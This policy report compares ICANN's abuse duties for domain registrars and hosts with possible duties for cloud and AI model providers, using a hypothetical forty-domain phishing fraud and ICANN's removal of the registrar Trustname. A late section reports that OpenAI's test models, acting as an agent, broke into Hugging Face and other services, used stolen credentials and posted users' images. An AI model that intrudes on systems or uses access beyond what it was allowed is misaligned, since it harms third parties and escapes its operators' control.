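# Abuse duties of domain registrars and hosts as a model for cloud and AI providers

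## The companies that can act on abuse, from domain names to AI models

Domain registrars sell internet domain names such as example.com, and hosting providers, or hosts, store the pages those names lead to. Criminals buy from both, usually without disclosing their purpose. Since April 2024, registrars' contracts with ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the top of the domain name system, have required them to act promptly on evidence of "DNS abuse". The term covers only five things, defined in ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement*: malware, botnets (networks of infected computers under an attacker's control), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fraudulent site), and spam that delivers any of these. Hosts have related statutory duties, for example in the European Union.

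Companies that rent out computing power or sell access to AI models also have customers who abuse their services, and the domain industry is an obvious place to look for rules that might suit them. But every domain name has to be entered in a central list, and a rule that works for registrars may work only because of that list. Finding out whether it would work elsewhere requires knowing what the different companies in each industry do.

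### From a web address to a page

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the worldwide directory that translates names into the numerical addresses of computers. When someone types example.com into a browser, a program called a resolver looks up the address. It queries a root server, which directs it to the server for .com. The .com server directs it to the name's own server, which supplies the address, according to freeCodeCamp's *How DNS Works*. The browser then requests the page from the computer at that address, so no part of the page passes through the DNS.

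Each ending has one registry, the organisation that keeps the master list of names under that ending. There were 1,591 endings in July 2024, according to *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study of where phishers prefer to buy their names. Registries typically leave the selling to registrars. ICANN has accredited more than two thousand registrars, according to *The Domain Name Registration Process* (ICANN, 2023). A registrar sells a name to a buyer, known as the registrant, takes the registrant's contact details and enters the name in the registry's list.

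Sometimes a reseller stands between the registrar and the registrant. Resellers have no contract with the registry and use the registrar's credentials, according to *Domain Lingo 101*, a glossary from Public Interest Registry, which runs .org. ICANN does not accredit resellers. Its *Domain Name Industry* states that ICANN holds the registrar accountable for every name its resellers register.

These companies do not need to store the page, because the host provides the server space and the numerical address. Many registrars also sell hosting, but ICANN's contracts cover only the domain name. The contracts also exclude country endings such as .de and .nl, where local law and the local registry's practices determine what happens to abusive names.

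Two people cannot both hold example.com, because a resolver would have no way to choose between their servers. Each ending therefore needs a single central list, kept by a registry, and every registrar that sells names under that ending must enter them in it. Any name under a generic ending (such as .com, .org or .top) has one registry and one registrar, and both have signed contracts with ICANN.

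### From a prompt to an answer

An online shop might have a chat assistant on its website. When a customer, the end user, types a question, the shop's software adds instructions and sends both to a model API provider, a company that runs an AI model and lets other firms' software send it requests. An API, or application programming interface, is the agreed form for such requests. Each request includes a key that identifies the account it belongs to. The provider runs the model on specialised chips, which it owns or rents from a cloud compute provider, and returns an answer that the shop's software displays.

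So the chain has a link for each party, much as the domain trade does, but nobody keeps a master list of accounts, models or customers. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues had to search more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles, press releases and company blogs, to find out who supplies whom (*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, 2026). They identified about 9,700 organisations and warn that such a search misses private deals. A domain registry can look up the equivalent information about its domain names in its own database. Cen and colleagues also found that one company often fills several roles. OpenAI, for instance, is a research laboratory, a model provider and a chatbot operator.

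Resale complicates matters further. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud compute provider, also sells access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic through Amazon Bedrock. According to the European edition of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS makes customers responsible for their end users' inputs and outputs, runs automated abuse checks, and reserves the right to suspend access. For certain models, it keeps some or all of the traffic for up to 30 days but does not share it with the models' developers, so they may never see the evidence that someone misused their models. A registrar, by contrast, has to answer to ICANN for names that its resellers sold.

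*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, distinguishes developers that release complete models to the public from those that allow only restricted access through an API. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a machine they own or rent, so no request reaches the developer. They can also alter the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that such changes can remove safety features or add capabilities, and that the risk may be greater once a developer has released the weights. The cloud compute provider can still act on abuse if the user rents the machine, but no supplier can if the user owns it.

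### A fraud with forty names

This report uses one hypothetical case from here on. A fraudster buys 40 domain names through a reseller, all resembling bank names and sharing one generic ending. He rents a server, puts fake login pages on it and points the 40 names at them. He then opens an account with a model API provider, has the model write thousands of text messages and emails about locked bank accounts, and sends them in batches, each with a different domain name.

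Forty domains is a modest number for one campaign. In earlier work that Nosyk and colleagues review, researchers found that buyers had registered 80% of spam domains in groups, and 10% in batches of more than 200. Fraudsters buy in bulk so that each name is expendable, and a bank that gets one of forty suspended stops only a fortieth of the campaign.

| Company | What it could switch off | What would go on working |
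|---|---|---|
| Reseller | The fraudster's customer account and, through the registrar, the 40 names | The server, its pages and the model account |
| Registrar | Any or all of the 40 names | The server, its pages and any names from other registrars |
| Registry | The 40 names, and any others he holds under that ending, whoever sold them | The server, its pages and any names under other endings |
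| Hosting provider | The fake pages, or the whole server, behind all 40 names at once | The names, ready to point at another server |
| Model API provider | The fraudster's account with that provider | The names, the pages and every message already written |
| Cloud compute provider | The machines it rents to the model API provider, and so the model for many other customers | The names, the pages and every message already written |

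No company in the table can end the fraud alone. The host can do the most with a single action because all 40 names lead to its server, but the fraudster can rent another server and redirect the names to it. Suspending the names costs him what he paid for them, but the pages stay on the server and can reappear under a new name. The ICANN Security and Stability Advisory Committee's *Report on an Interoperable Approach to Addressing Abuse Handling in the DNS* (2021) acknowledges this limit.

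Registrars also tend to suspend names one at a time. A registrar that receives proof of abuse involving one of the 40 names has no contractual duty to check the other 39, even if they are in the same customer account. The *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) from the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which makes ICANN's policy for generic endings, proposes such a duty. Until it takes effect, a fraudster may lose one name and keep using the rest.

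The model API provider is in a weaker position than either. If it closes the fraudster's account on the day the messages go out, the victims will still receive them. It can prevent the next batch, but only if the fraudster does not switch to another provider or an open-weight model.

Some of these measures also affect far more than the abuse. A registrar cannot remove a single page; it can only disable the whole domain name, along with its email and subdomains. ICANN gives the example of a car dealership whose franchisee's subdomain contains a phishing page. Suspending the name would cut off the corporate email and all the other franchises, so the registrar asks the dealership to remove the page instead. Suspending the 40 names would not cause this problem, because the fraudster bought them for the fraud and no legitimate users depend on them.

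The same problem arises with AI models when the wrongdoer is one user of somebody else's app. The model API provider's customer is the business that built the app, and the provider may be unable to tell one end user from another. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends, but does not require, that businesses attach to each request a stable code for the person behind it, so that OpenAI can block that person without blocking other users. OpenAI warns that without the code, suspicious cybersecurity activity can lead to the whole organisation temporarily losing access. The blocks on individual users that OpenAI describes currently concern risky biology and chemistry, so someone using an app to write bank fraud would have to be blocked under some other rule. A domain registrant, by comparison, must supply a name, postal address, email address and telephone number. These may be false, but the registrar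 still knows which customer holds each domain.

### Three kinds of duty

A law or contract could require the companies in the table to act on reports of abuse, to look for abuse without waiting for a report, or to screen customers before serving them.

Registrars' main duty is to act on evidence of abuse, and in practice much of it comes from outsiders. If a bank sends a registrar a domain name with a screenshot of the fake login page found there, the registrar must investigate and, if the evidence is sound, stop or disrupt the abuse. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) sets duties for online intermediaries and rules out any general obligation on them to monitor. Article 16 requires hosting services to give anyone an electronic way to report content they consider illegal. *Who does the DSA apply to?*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, includes cloud providers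 among hosting services.

Looking for abuse before anyone reports it costs more than responding to complaints and has no natural stopping point. ICANN encourages registrars to monitor the names they have sold but does not require them to, although registries do run technical analyses of the names under their endings. Model API providers have voluntarily gone further. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk, warns an organisation that repeatedly exceeds the threshold, and usually cuts off access if this continues for seven days. AWS also runs its automated checks without waiting for a complaint.

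A phishing page has to be public to work, so banks, security firms and victims can all find and report it. A prompt passes between a customer and a provider, and hardly anyone else can see it. A duty to act on reports would therefore apply less often to a model API provider, while a duty to look for abuse would fall on a company whose machines already process every request. Whether customers should accept that much inspection is a separate and serious question.

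Screening takes place before any abuse occurs. Nosyk and colleagues report that the registry for Denmark's .dk verifies registrants' identities, and that those for .eu, .nl and .be use machine learning to pick out suspicious names before they go live. For companies that rent out computing power, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers identity verification and a way to classify what customers run on the machines. In the example, a good check might have stopped the sale of the 40 names, the server or the model account. Every honest customer would also have had to go through it, which is the usual objection to screening in all three industries.

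### Testing whether a duty would transfer

It is useful to ask what each part of the domain system needs in order to work, and whether cloud and AI services have it. Registrars and model API providers both sell accounts to strangers over the internet, but that similarity does not show that a rule for one would work for the other.

A registrar must publish an email address or web form for abuse reports and confirm that each report has arrived. Any cloud or AI company could start doing the same immediately. The registry's power to suspend all 40 names is harder to copy. It can do this whichever registrar or reseller sold them, because every seller has to use the registry's list. A fraudster's accounts with four model API providers appear on no common list, and no organisation above the providers can close them all.

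Seven members of ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee wrote in a dissent from the committee's 2021 report that internet companies generally decide for themselves how much to spend on fighting abuse, and that only governments can compel them. They called ICANN "a perhaps singular exception" because it has some contractual authority over the companies in its field, and noted that hosting has no equivalent.

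The GNSO's proposed search for related names, however, would not need the central list. The registrar could use information it can already reach, such as whether names are in the same customer account, follow a common naming pattern or share the servers that supply their addresses.

The check would also cover only the names that registrar had sold. If the fraudster had bought ten names from each of four registrars, a check at one of them would find the other nine it had sold him but none of the thirty he had bought from the others. A model API provider searching its own accounts for the same customer would face much the same limit.

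## How ICANN binds registrars and removes those that refuse

A domain name works only if it is in its registry's central list. Under generic endings, ICANN chooses the registries and accredits the registrars that may add names to those lists. This gives ICANN power over registrars, although it has no police powers and no statute obliges them to obey it.

### Why a registrar needs ICANN

The root servers direct every query about a .com name to the same registry, so only that registry can make the name work. ICANN designates the registry for a generic ending through a standard contract, the *Registry Agreement* (2026).

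If an unaccredited seller sold the fraudster a .com name and recorded the sale only in its own files, the name would not work. Resolvers would query the .com registry, which would have no entry for it, and his victims would see an error message. Enthusiasts run alternative roots with their own endings, but those names work only for people who have changed their computer's settings, and a phisher needs links that work for strangers.

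Accreditation is valuable because it gives a registrar access to the registry's list of names. ICANN's *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2023), or RAA, gives a registrar the right "to insert and renew registration of Registered Names in the Registry Database" and states that ICANN ordinarily requires registries to use accredited registrars. A registrar that loses its accreditation can no longer sell a working .com name, though it keeps its website, staff and customer records. No model API provider depends on a shared list like this.

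### The chain of contracts

ICANN signs one contract with the registry and another with the registrar. The registrar also has agreements with the registry, whose list it uses, with each registrant, and with any resellers it sells through. ICANN therefore has no contract with the fraudster or with the reseller that sold him the 40 names.

Section 3.12 of the RAA closes that gap by making the registrar responsible for its services even when a reseller performs them. The registrar must have a written agreement with each reseller that enables the registrar to meet its obligations to ICANN. Com Laude's *ICANN obligations relating to the provision of registrar services by third parties*, one registrar's list of such terms, illustrates what resellers must do. A reseller must tell a customer who asks which registrar handles the name's registration. It must not knowingly accept names from a privacy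 service, which hides the holder's contact details, unless the registrar has approved the service or ICANN has accredited it.

If the fraudster's reseller ignores a bank's report, ICANN can pursue the registrar. The registrar cannot excuse itself by saying that the customer was the reseller's. It can also act without the reseller's help, because the registry accepts instructions about a domain name from the registrar that registered it.

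The chain may protect a reseller's own customers less, because someone who pays for a name through an intermediary may have no standing as its holder. ICANN's *Consideration of Reconsideration Request 25-2* (2026) concerns a man who complained that a registrar had not sent him renewal notices for hitechbuy.com, a name he said he had registered through a reseller. ICANN's compliance staff closed the complaint after determining that the reseller, not he, had been the registrant at the time.

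The registrar's terms for its customers are at the bottom of the chain, and they can be much stricter than the registrar's conduct. Trustname, an Estonian registrar, warned customers that they could lose all their associated domains if they broke its rules. ICANN later removed Trustname for failing to act on abuse.

### How one vote bound every registrar

The 2013 RAA already required registrars to take "reasonable and prompt steps to investigate and respond appropriately" to abuse reports. Murphy (2023), in *Registries and registrars vote 'Yes' to new DNS abuse rules*, called this "pretty vague and barely enforceable". A registrar could reply to a report about a phishing page, leave the page running and still argue that it had responded appropriately.

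In 2019 a group of registries and registrars, including Public Interest Registry and GoDaddy, published a voluntary Framework to Address Abuse. It covered the same five kinds of DNS abuse that ICANN's contracts now list. But a registrar that relied on abusive customers for its income had no reason to sign.

In November 2022 the groups representing registries and registrars proposed negotiating a binding rule with ICANN, according to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2024). A common duty would benefit companies that already acted on reports, because competitors that did not would have to bear the same costs. The groups also set limits, which ICANN accepted. The amendments would deal only with DNS abuse, would leave out other website content and access to registrants' data, and would not make registries or registrars pass requirements on to others.

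The text that ICANN (2023) put to the vote keeps the registrar's duty to investigate and adds a duty to act. Under the new section 3.18.2, a registrar must promptly take appropriate action to stop or disrupt DNS abuse when it has "actionable evidence", meaning enough information to reasonably determine that a domain name is being used for that abuse.

The new text sets no deadline for stopping the abuse. The negotiators considered prescribing specific actions and response times, but feared that this would affect owners of hijacked names disproportionately and lead to slow responses where speed mattered. ICANN therefore has to argue, case by case, that a registrar did not act promptly.

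The RAA lets a large enough majority amend every registrar's contract. Negotiating new terms separately with thousands of registrars would have taken years, and the worst of them could have refused. According to ICANN's *Voting Process* (2023), registrars holding 90% of the domain names had to vote yes, and those that abstained or failed to vote were counted as voting no. Resellers could not vote.

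A few very large companies could have dominated a vote weighted by domain names, so the RAA counts no group of affiliated registrars as having more names than the fifth-largest group. If the largest group had 60 million names and the fifth-largest had 10 million, the largest would count as having 10 million. Registries voted separately on matching changes to their own contract. Approval required the support of registries that held a majority of the agreements and paid two-thirds of the fees ICANN received from registries.

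Voting opened on 9 October 2023, and both groups had passed their thresholds by 7 November. ICANN's board approved the amendments on 21 January 2024, and they took effect on 5 April, after 60 days' notice. They bound every registrar without its signature, including those that had voted no. A registrar could avoid them only by giving up selling names under generic endings. Trustname could not vote because its contract dates from 12 January 2024, five weeks after the voting closed.

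In EuroDNS's *Exercise your voting power for a safer internet*, a registrar's representative on the negotiating team wrote that the amendments would create a cross-border duty of a kind governments had struggled to achieve, though he admitted he might not be impartial. He also pointed out that no global organisation oversees hosting providers.

The RAA covers only generic endings, which ICANN delegates under registry agreements, so these duties don't apply to names under country endings. Many country registries were running before ICANN was founded in 1998. If the fraudster had bought his 40 names under .de, ICANN could not have enforced any of these duties, even if the seller was an accredited registrar. Between June 2025 and May 2026, ICANN closed 471 phishing complaints because they were about names under country endings.

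### From complaint to termination

Someone who finds a phishing site is supposed to report it to the registrar first. If the registrar does nothing, the person can complain to ICANN's Contractual Compliance department through a web form. The staff check whether the contracts cover the matter and whether the complainant has shown that the registrar knew about the phishing. If so, they send the registrar the complaint and the evidence, and request specific records and explanations by a set date.

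The table follows phishing complaints through these steps. The totals come from monthly figures that ICANN (2026) published for June 2025 to May 2026.

| Step | What ICANN does | Phishing total over the 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Checks that it can act | 11,486 |
| First notice | Asks the registrar for evidence that it has complied | 203 |
| Second notice | Asks again after a missing or inadequate answer | 40 |
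| Third notice | Asks a last time | 6 |
| Escalated notice | Warns the registrar, sometimes without any earlier notice if it has repeated an old violation | 18 |
| Breach notice | Publishes the violation and sets a date for curing it | 1 |
| Suspension | Bars the registrar from taking on new names for up to a year | 0 |
| Termination | Ends the accreditation | 0 |

In an average month ICANN received 957 phishing complaints and sent 16.9 first notices, about one for every 57 complaints. Most complaints fail for reasons that have little to do with ICANN's willingness to act. It closed an average of 827 a month without contacting a registrar. In 371 of those cases the domain name was already suspended, and in another 342 the complainant had no proof of having reported the abuse to the registrar or registry. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Twelve-Month Trends on DNS Abuse Reporting* explains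 that staff often write back and forth with complainants before closing a case.

People must report abuse to the registrar before complaining to ICANN because the registrar's contractual duty to stop abuse begins when it has evidence. If nobody has sent it any, ICANN will usually struggle to show a breach. ICANN therefore won't act on a complaint from someone who hasn't gone to the registrar first, however good the evidence.

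April 2026 distorts the averages. Phishing complaints jumped to 3,988 that month, nearly six times the average of the other eleven months, while first notices rose only to 30. In May ICANN closed 5,034 phishing complaints without contacting a registrar, 99% of them on one of the two grounds above. Somebody had probably been filing complaints in bulk without checking whether the names still worked. Excluding April, ICANN sent about one first notice for every 43 complaints, which is still low. In the months before the May backlog, complaints failed more often for lack of a report to the registrar than because the name was already suspended.

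Complaints that do reach a registrar usually lead to action. ICANN closed 202 phishing cases with registrars over the year, and in 136 of them the registrar had suspended the domain name. In another 44, the registrar did not have actionable evidence. ICANN sent 203 first notices but only 40 second ones, which also suggests that most registrars answer adequately the first time.

A single case can cover many names. In the first six months of the new rules, from April to October 2024, ICANN opened 192 investigations and resolved 154, leading to the suspension of more than 2,700 names and the disabling of over 350 phishing websites, according to ICANN's *New Report* (2024). That is an average of roughly 18 suspended names per resolved case, so one complaint about the fraudster could in principle deal with all 40 of his names if the complainant listed them.

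The pace does not seem to have increased since. The early figure works out to 32 investigations a month, compared with about 21 first notices a month in 2025–26 for all five kinds of abuse. The counts are not fully comparable because the earlier one includes registries and some later cases began with an escalated notice.

Police and other public authorities in a registrar's own country can report abuse separately, under section 3.18.3 of the RAA. ICANN sent registrars no notices under that section in the twelve months. Registrars may be answering the police promptly, or the police may not complain to ICANN when registrars ignore them.

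### Trustname

The first registrar to lose its accreditation over DNS abuse was Trustname, the trading name of Fewmoretaps OÜ, in the summer of 2026. It was small, with fewer than 1,500 names under generic endings, and it advertised itself as "bulletproof", meaning that it shielded customers from complaints. Murphy (2026), in *"Bulletproof" registrar takes a bullet to the head*, reports that Trustname promised to remove names only if it received court orders from all three of the United States, Estonia and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

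ICANN first tried to correct this privately. Its staff found that Trustname had closed some reports without investigating them because the sender used a free email service. Trustname introduced a remediation plan on 16 February 2026, but the violations continued. On 10 June, ICANN published the first *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026).

In one case, Trustname had confirmed that a customer had registered a name and was using it to spread malware. Suspending the name would have harmed no innocent party, but Trustname instead told the customer to remove the malicious content, warned him that it might suspend the name within three business days, and advised him to be "fully ready for domain migration". In another case, someone sent technical evidence of malware and received a message that the report was closed because of an invalid "support code", although Trustname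 told ICANN it had investigated. In a third, a name was used to impersonate an organisation that settles domain name disputes, in order to collect registrants' personal information.

The notice also shows how long the early steps can take. In one of the cases, ICANN sent a first notice on 17 April and gave Trustname a week to reply. It found the reply inadequate, sent an escalated notice on 29 April and a follow-up on 27 May, and declared a breach on 10 June, 54 days after the first notice. Trustname then had another 21 days to fix the breach.

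Before those 21 days were up, ICANN sent a second *Notice of Breach*, this time over names that imitated banks and a government tax agency. The person who reported them had supplied the web addresses, the names of the institutions and screenshots of the fake login pages, but Trustname asked for evidence that was already in the reports. It suspended the names only after ICANN contacted it, several weeks after the first reports. The fraudster's 40 names would have been the same kind of case, and a delay of several weeks would have given him ample time to send all the messages he had written.

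The third *Notice of Breach*, of 16 July, concerned one domain name used for phishing and stealing payment-card details. Trustname had all the information it needed on 2 July but didn't confirm the abuse until 11 July. It then told ICANN that it had applied "clientHold", a status that stops a name from working. Two days later, ICANN found the name still active. Trustname said it had removed the status by accident and had now restored it, but the name was still active on 14 July. The suspension took effect only after another message.

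ICANN caught this because anyone can look up a suspended domain name and see whether it still works. An outsider cannot look up whether a model API provider has closed an account, and would have to rely on the provider's word or get access to its records.

Trustname responded to each notice by promising better procedures, but ICANN could not tell how the latest procedures differed from those already tried. Meanwhile, the median share of Trustname's domains reported for phishing rose from about 0.7% in January to about 10% by August, according to ICANN measurements cited in CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate*. ICANN sent a fourth breach notice on 26 August and terminated Trustname's accreditation the next day, effective 11 September.

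In *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026), NetBeacon, an institute that measures DNS abuse, gives two separate grounds for ICANN's decision. Trustname had missed a deadline for curing a breach, and it had committed four breaches in twelve months, when three are enough for termination. The second ground matters with a registrar like Trustname, which could otherwise have gone on for years suspending each name once ICANN asked about it and calling the matter closed. ICANN sent Trustname four notices in 78 days, the most it has sent any registrar under these rules.

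The customers' domain names stayed active after termination, because ICANN moves them in bulk to another accredited registrar. The departing registrar may propose the new one, or ICANN may pick it through a competition. Customers pay nothing for the move and keep their expiry dates. They can switch registrars again later, although ICANN's *Bulk Transfers* notes that the new registrar may refuse transfers out for the first 60 days.

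This protects honest customers, who would otherwise lose their websites and email because of their registrar's misconduct, but at first it also protects dishonest ones. If Trustname still had fewer than 1,500 names in August, the 10% reported for phishing numbered fewer than 150, and any still in use would have moved to the new registrar with the rest. The new registrar has the same duty to act on evidence of abuse and is presumably more willing to do so.

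### One termination in 29 months

NetBeacon takes the case as proof that the amendments "have teeth", and a comparison with an earlier case supports that. In 2008 ICANN removed EstDomains, another registrar with Estonian connections, after an Estonian court had convicted its president of credit card fraud, money laundering and document forgery. CircleID's *ICANN: Termination of Registrar EstDomains to Go Ahead* (2008) explains that the contract allowed termination for such a conviction. ICANN therefore had to wait for a criminal court to act, whereas against Trustname it needed only its own correspondence and the terms of a contract.

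A single termination in nearly 29 months does not prove that ICANN is lax. A sanction that every registrar fears should rarely need to be used, and few phishing cases get beyond a first notice. ICANN lists 3,323 registrars, but that number is misleading because Murphy found that almost half belong to one business, which uses them to catch expiring names.

Other terminations are fairly common. Reports by Murphy and CircleID cover at least 18 between January and August 2026, mostly of registrars that had stopped paying their fees. At least 15 of those companies apparently had no domain names left to manage. ICANN can clearly end a contract, but it has mostly done so with companies that had effectively stopped operating.

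Trustname was an easy target because it was tiny, published its refusal to cooperate on its own website, and admitted to ICANN that its responses had been slow. Even so, ICANN took more than six months after the February remediation plan to terminate it. The share of its names reported for phishing kept rising while it was supposed to be fixing the problems, and the termination did little for people defrauded in the meantime.

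A large registrar that was merely slow would be much harder for ICANN to deal with. Removing it could mean moving millions of domain names to other registrars, most of them held by people who had done nothing wrong, so ICANN would have good reason to hesitate. It could also stay below three breaches a year by answering ICANN's notices properly while neglecting everyone else's reports. Trustname's case shows that ICANN will remove a registrar that openly refuses its duties, but it is weak evidence of how ICANN would treat one that does the minimum.

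ICANN's complaint figures would not necessarily reveal that kind of registrar either. They depend on people reporting abuse to the right company, keeping proof of the report and then complaining to ICANN. Someone who receives a scam text about a locked bank account may not know which registrar sold the domain name in the link.

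## Finding the company that can act on a report

Someone who receives one of the fraudster's text messages has almost no clues except the link. They can use it to find the registrar, because every domain name under a generic top-level domain, such as .com, has a public record that lists its registrar. Finding the host takes more work, and the result is less reliable. The recipient can't tell from the message which company's model wrote it.

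### From a link to a registrar

For decades people looked up these records through a service called WHOIS. According to ICANN (2025), the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP) became the definitive source for generic endings on 28 January 2025. Its answers are easier for software to read than WHOIS's. A bank employee can enter the domain name on ICANN's free Lookup page and see the registrar's name, the dates of registration and expiry, and the servers that supply the domain's address.

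ICANN's rules on registration data also require the registrar to supply an abuse email address and telephone number for each name's record. Each registrar must keep a dedicated contact for the police in its own country, according to ICANN's *Registrar Abuse Reports*. The record might not include the reseller, but this hardly matters because the registrar is responsible for names sold by the reseller.

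The lookup works only if registries and registrars run it properly, and at first many didn't. Less than six weeks before the switch, ICANN (2024) warned them that conformance with the RDAP specifications was "still very low".

Until 2018 the record usually showed the registrant's contact details as well. Registrars have hidden these for most names since the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect that year, according to the registrar Dynadot. They must instead publish an email address or a link to a web form for contacting the registrant, and most choose the form, according to Domain Incite's *Whois about to get even more useless*. Police, security researchers and others with a legitimate interest can request the hidden details through an ICANN service, but only some registrars take part, and the rest have their own procedures.

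The change did little to shield the fraudster from reports, because his details were probably false anyway and the record still names the registrar. But it made two related jobs harder. If a phishing page turns up on a florist's hacked website, the bank can no longer find the florist's telephone number in the record and has to rely on someone reading the form. Investigators also used to be able to search the records for every domain name with the same email address, which might have exposed all 40 of the fraudster's names at once. Now usually only the registrar can make that connection.

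### From a page to its host

To find the host, the bank looks up the numerical address the domain name points to, then looks up who holds that address. Five regional registries distribute internet addresses in blocks and keep public records of the holders. RIPE NCC, for instance, serves Europe and the Middle East, and APNIC serves the Asia-Pacific region.

The holder is often not the company that rents out the server. A telecoms company may hold a large block of IP addresses and pass part of it to a data centre, which rents machines to a small hosting firm, and the public record may list only the telecoms company. An intermediary can also hide the host. Many websites use a company such as Cloudflare to receive visitors' requests and fetch the pages from the host, so the lookup leads to Cloudflare, and the bank has to ask it to pass the report on.

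Even when the right organisation is on record, its abuse contact may not work. Europe's registry has required a contact since 2012, but RIPE (2017), the community that sets its policy, acknowledged that many were out of date and introduced checks. *Abuse-c Validation & ASN Cleanup* (Walder and Schmidt, 2023) reports that by late 2023 an automated test covered about 2,000 contacts a week, and 6–8% failed. The test checks only that the mailbox exists and accepts mail, so a contact can pass even if nobody reads the messages.

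The figures for the Asia-Pacific region look worse. On 17 August 2026, 2,359 of APNIC's 10,815 active accounts (21.8%) had no validated abuse contact, although some still had time to respond to APNIC's request. The count is from APNIC staff's assessment of Kwan's *prop-172*, a proposal to define abuse in APNIC policy.

Ipregistry's *The Abuse Contact for an IP Address Is Often Nobody's Job* describes a test of 260 addresses in the region, drawn at random but weighted towards large blocks. Only 145 led to the network operator's abuse desk. Another 90 led to a national registry, which cannot disconnect the operator's customers, and 25 gave no usable contact. Ipregistry sells address data, so it benefits from showing that the public records are poor. In its examples, the older WHOIS service sometimes supplies a contact that RDAP omits, so the real gap is probably smaller, though few victims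 would think to try both.

Abuse reports can arrive at a working mailbox and still never reach anyone able to act on them (APNIC, 2026). Yu and Kwan's *prop-171* proposes that APNIC make the holder of an address block responsible for a reliable path from the published contact to whoever can deal with the abuse, but it adds no means of enforcement. APNIC's staff replied that members can already create separate contacts for their customers, and that checking how companies forward reports could take a great deal of work.

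The staff also objected to Kwan's definition of abuse, partly because the proposal described APNIC as responsible for holding address holders to account. They wrote that current policy does not require APNIC to investigate abuse or judge whether a holder responded adequately. APNIC records that its policy meeting held no consensus call on the definition. RIPE NCC can end the membership of an organisation that stays unreachable for a long time, but this rule does not penalise members for tolerating phishing.

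A central list can tell a victim which company to contact without obliging that company to do anything. The IP address registries keep lists much as the .com registry does, and no two holders can have the same address, but these registries lack a contract term like section 3.18 of the RAA.

### Registrar or host first

A bank that has found both the registrar and the host still has to choose which one to report to. The host is the better choice when a criminal has broken into an honest business's website, because it can remove one page without disabling the whole domain name. Suspending the fraudster's 40 names would harm nobody else, so the registrar is also a good choice in that case. But an outsider can't always tell a hacked site from one built for fraud.

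Every report takes staff time, so registrars and hosts each have a reason to say the other should handle it. Christian Dawson heads the i2Coalition, a trade association for internet infrastructure companies. He argues in *The Question Isn’t Whether the Harm Is Real* (CircleID, 2026) that measuring online harm does not settle who should deal with it. He was replying to Karen Rose and Greg Aaron, who consider ICANN's definition of DNS abuse too narrow because it leaves out many scams and frauds.

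Dawson is right that a large number of frauds involving domain names does not prove that registrars are best placed to stop them. But his members would bear much of the cost of a wider duty, and his argument does not help a victim decide where to send a report today.

ICANN requires victims to report abuse to the registrar before complaining to ICANN, and a report to the host doesn't count. Victims therefore have a reason to write to the registrar even when the host looks more suitable. If the domain name itself imitates a bank, it makes sense to report it to both companies at once. They may duplicate some work, but the page stops working as soon as either one acts.

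Shared tools spare victims some of this effort. NetBeacon's free service, Reporter, lets someone fill in a single form, then finds the registrar and forwards the report in a standard format. The group that represents registrars at ICANN offers the Abuse Contact Identifier, which lists contacts for a domain's registrar and host. Both tools depend on the quality of the public records they search, and a report still needs enough evidence for the registrar to act on.

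### How Hugging Face learned who had attacked it

AI models leave no comparable record. A text message about a locked bank account does not identify the model that wrote it, and the victim can't tell whether a model was involved.

A technically skilled victim may do no better. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company did not know which model was responsible, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement but had no way of knowing which AI company to tell.

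OpenAI discovered partly by accident that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. While investigating a security problem in its research systems, it found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI made the connection. Willison (2026) reconstructs these events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from a talk that OpenAI gave. The two companies had been in touch on 16 July, but neither had realised then that OpenAI's models were responsible.

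OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that models it was testing were responsible for the intrusion. That was five days after Hugging Face's disclosure and roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's police complaint was still open, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw it.

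Tracing network addresses might not have helped Hugging Face much. OpenAI found that its models had used an account at another company as a relay, so an address lookup could have led to a business that was itself a victim.

OpenAI could largely decide who else found out. Its models had entered four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners directly. Modal Labs, a cloud company, confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the agent had accessed its systems. When The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had informed the US government, the FBI declined to comment and OpenAI had not replied by publication.

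By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties and was working back through its records month by month, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI had also found 53 cases in which its agents had posted users' images on image-hosting sites, and was working with the hosts to remove them. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) welcomed OpenAI's new framework for disclosing such behaviour but described the process as "internal and voluntary". Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that a member of Congress has sought to add rules on containing models to a pending bill.

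OpenAI was in an unusually good position to trace the attack, because the models were running on its own systems and it had no wish to conceal the attack once it understood what had happened. If a paying customer had done the same thing through the API, OpenAI would have had to find that customer's requests among everyone else's. If the attacker had run an open-weight model on their own machine, no supplier would have had records to search.

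### Identifiers for agents and marks on output

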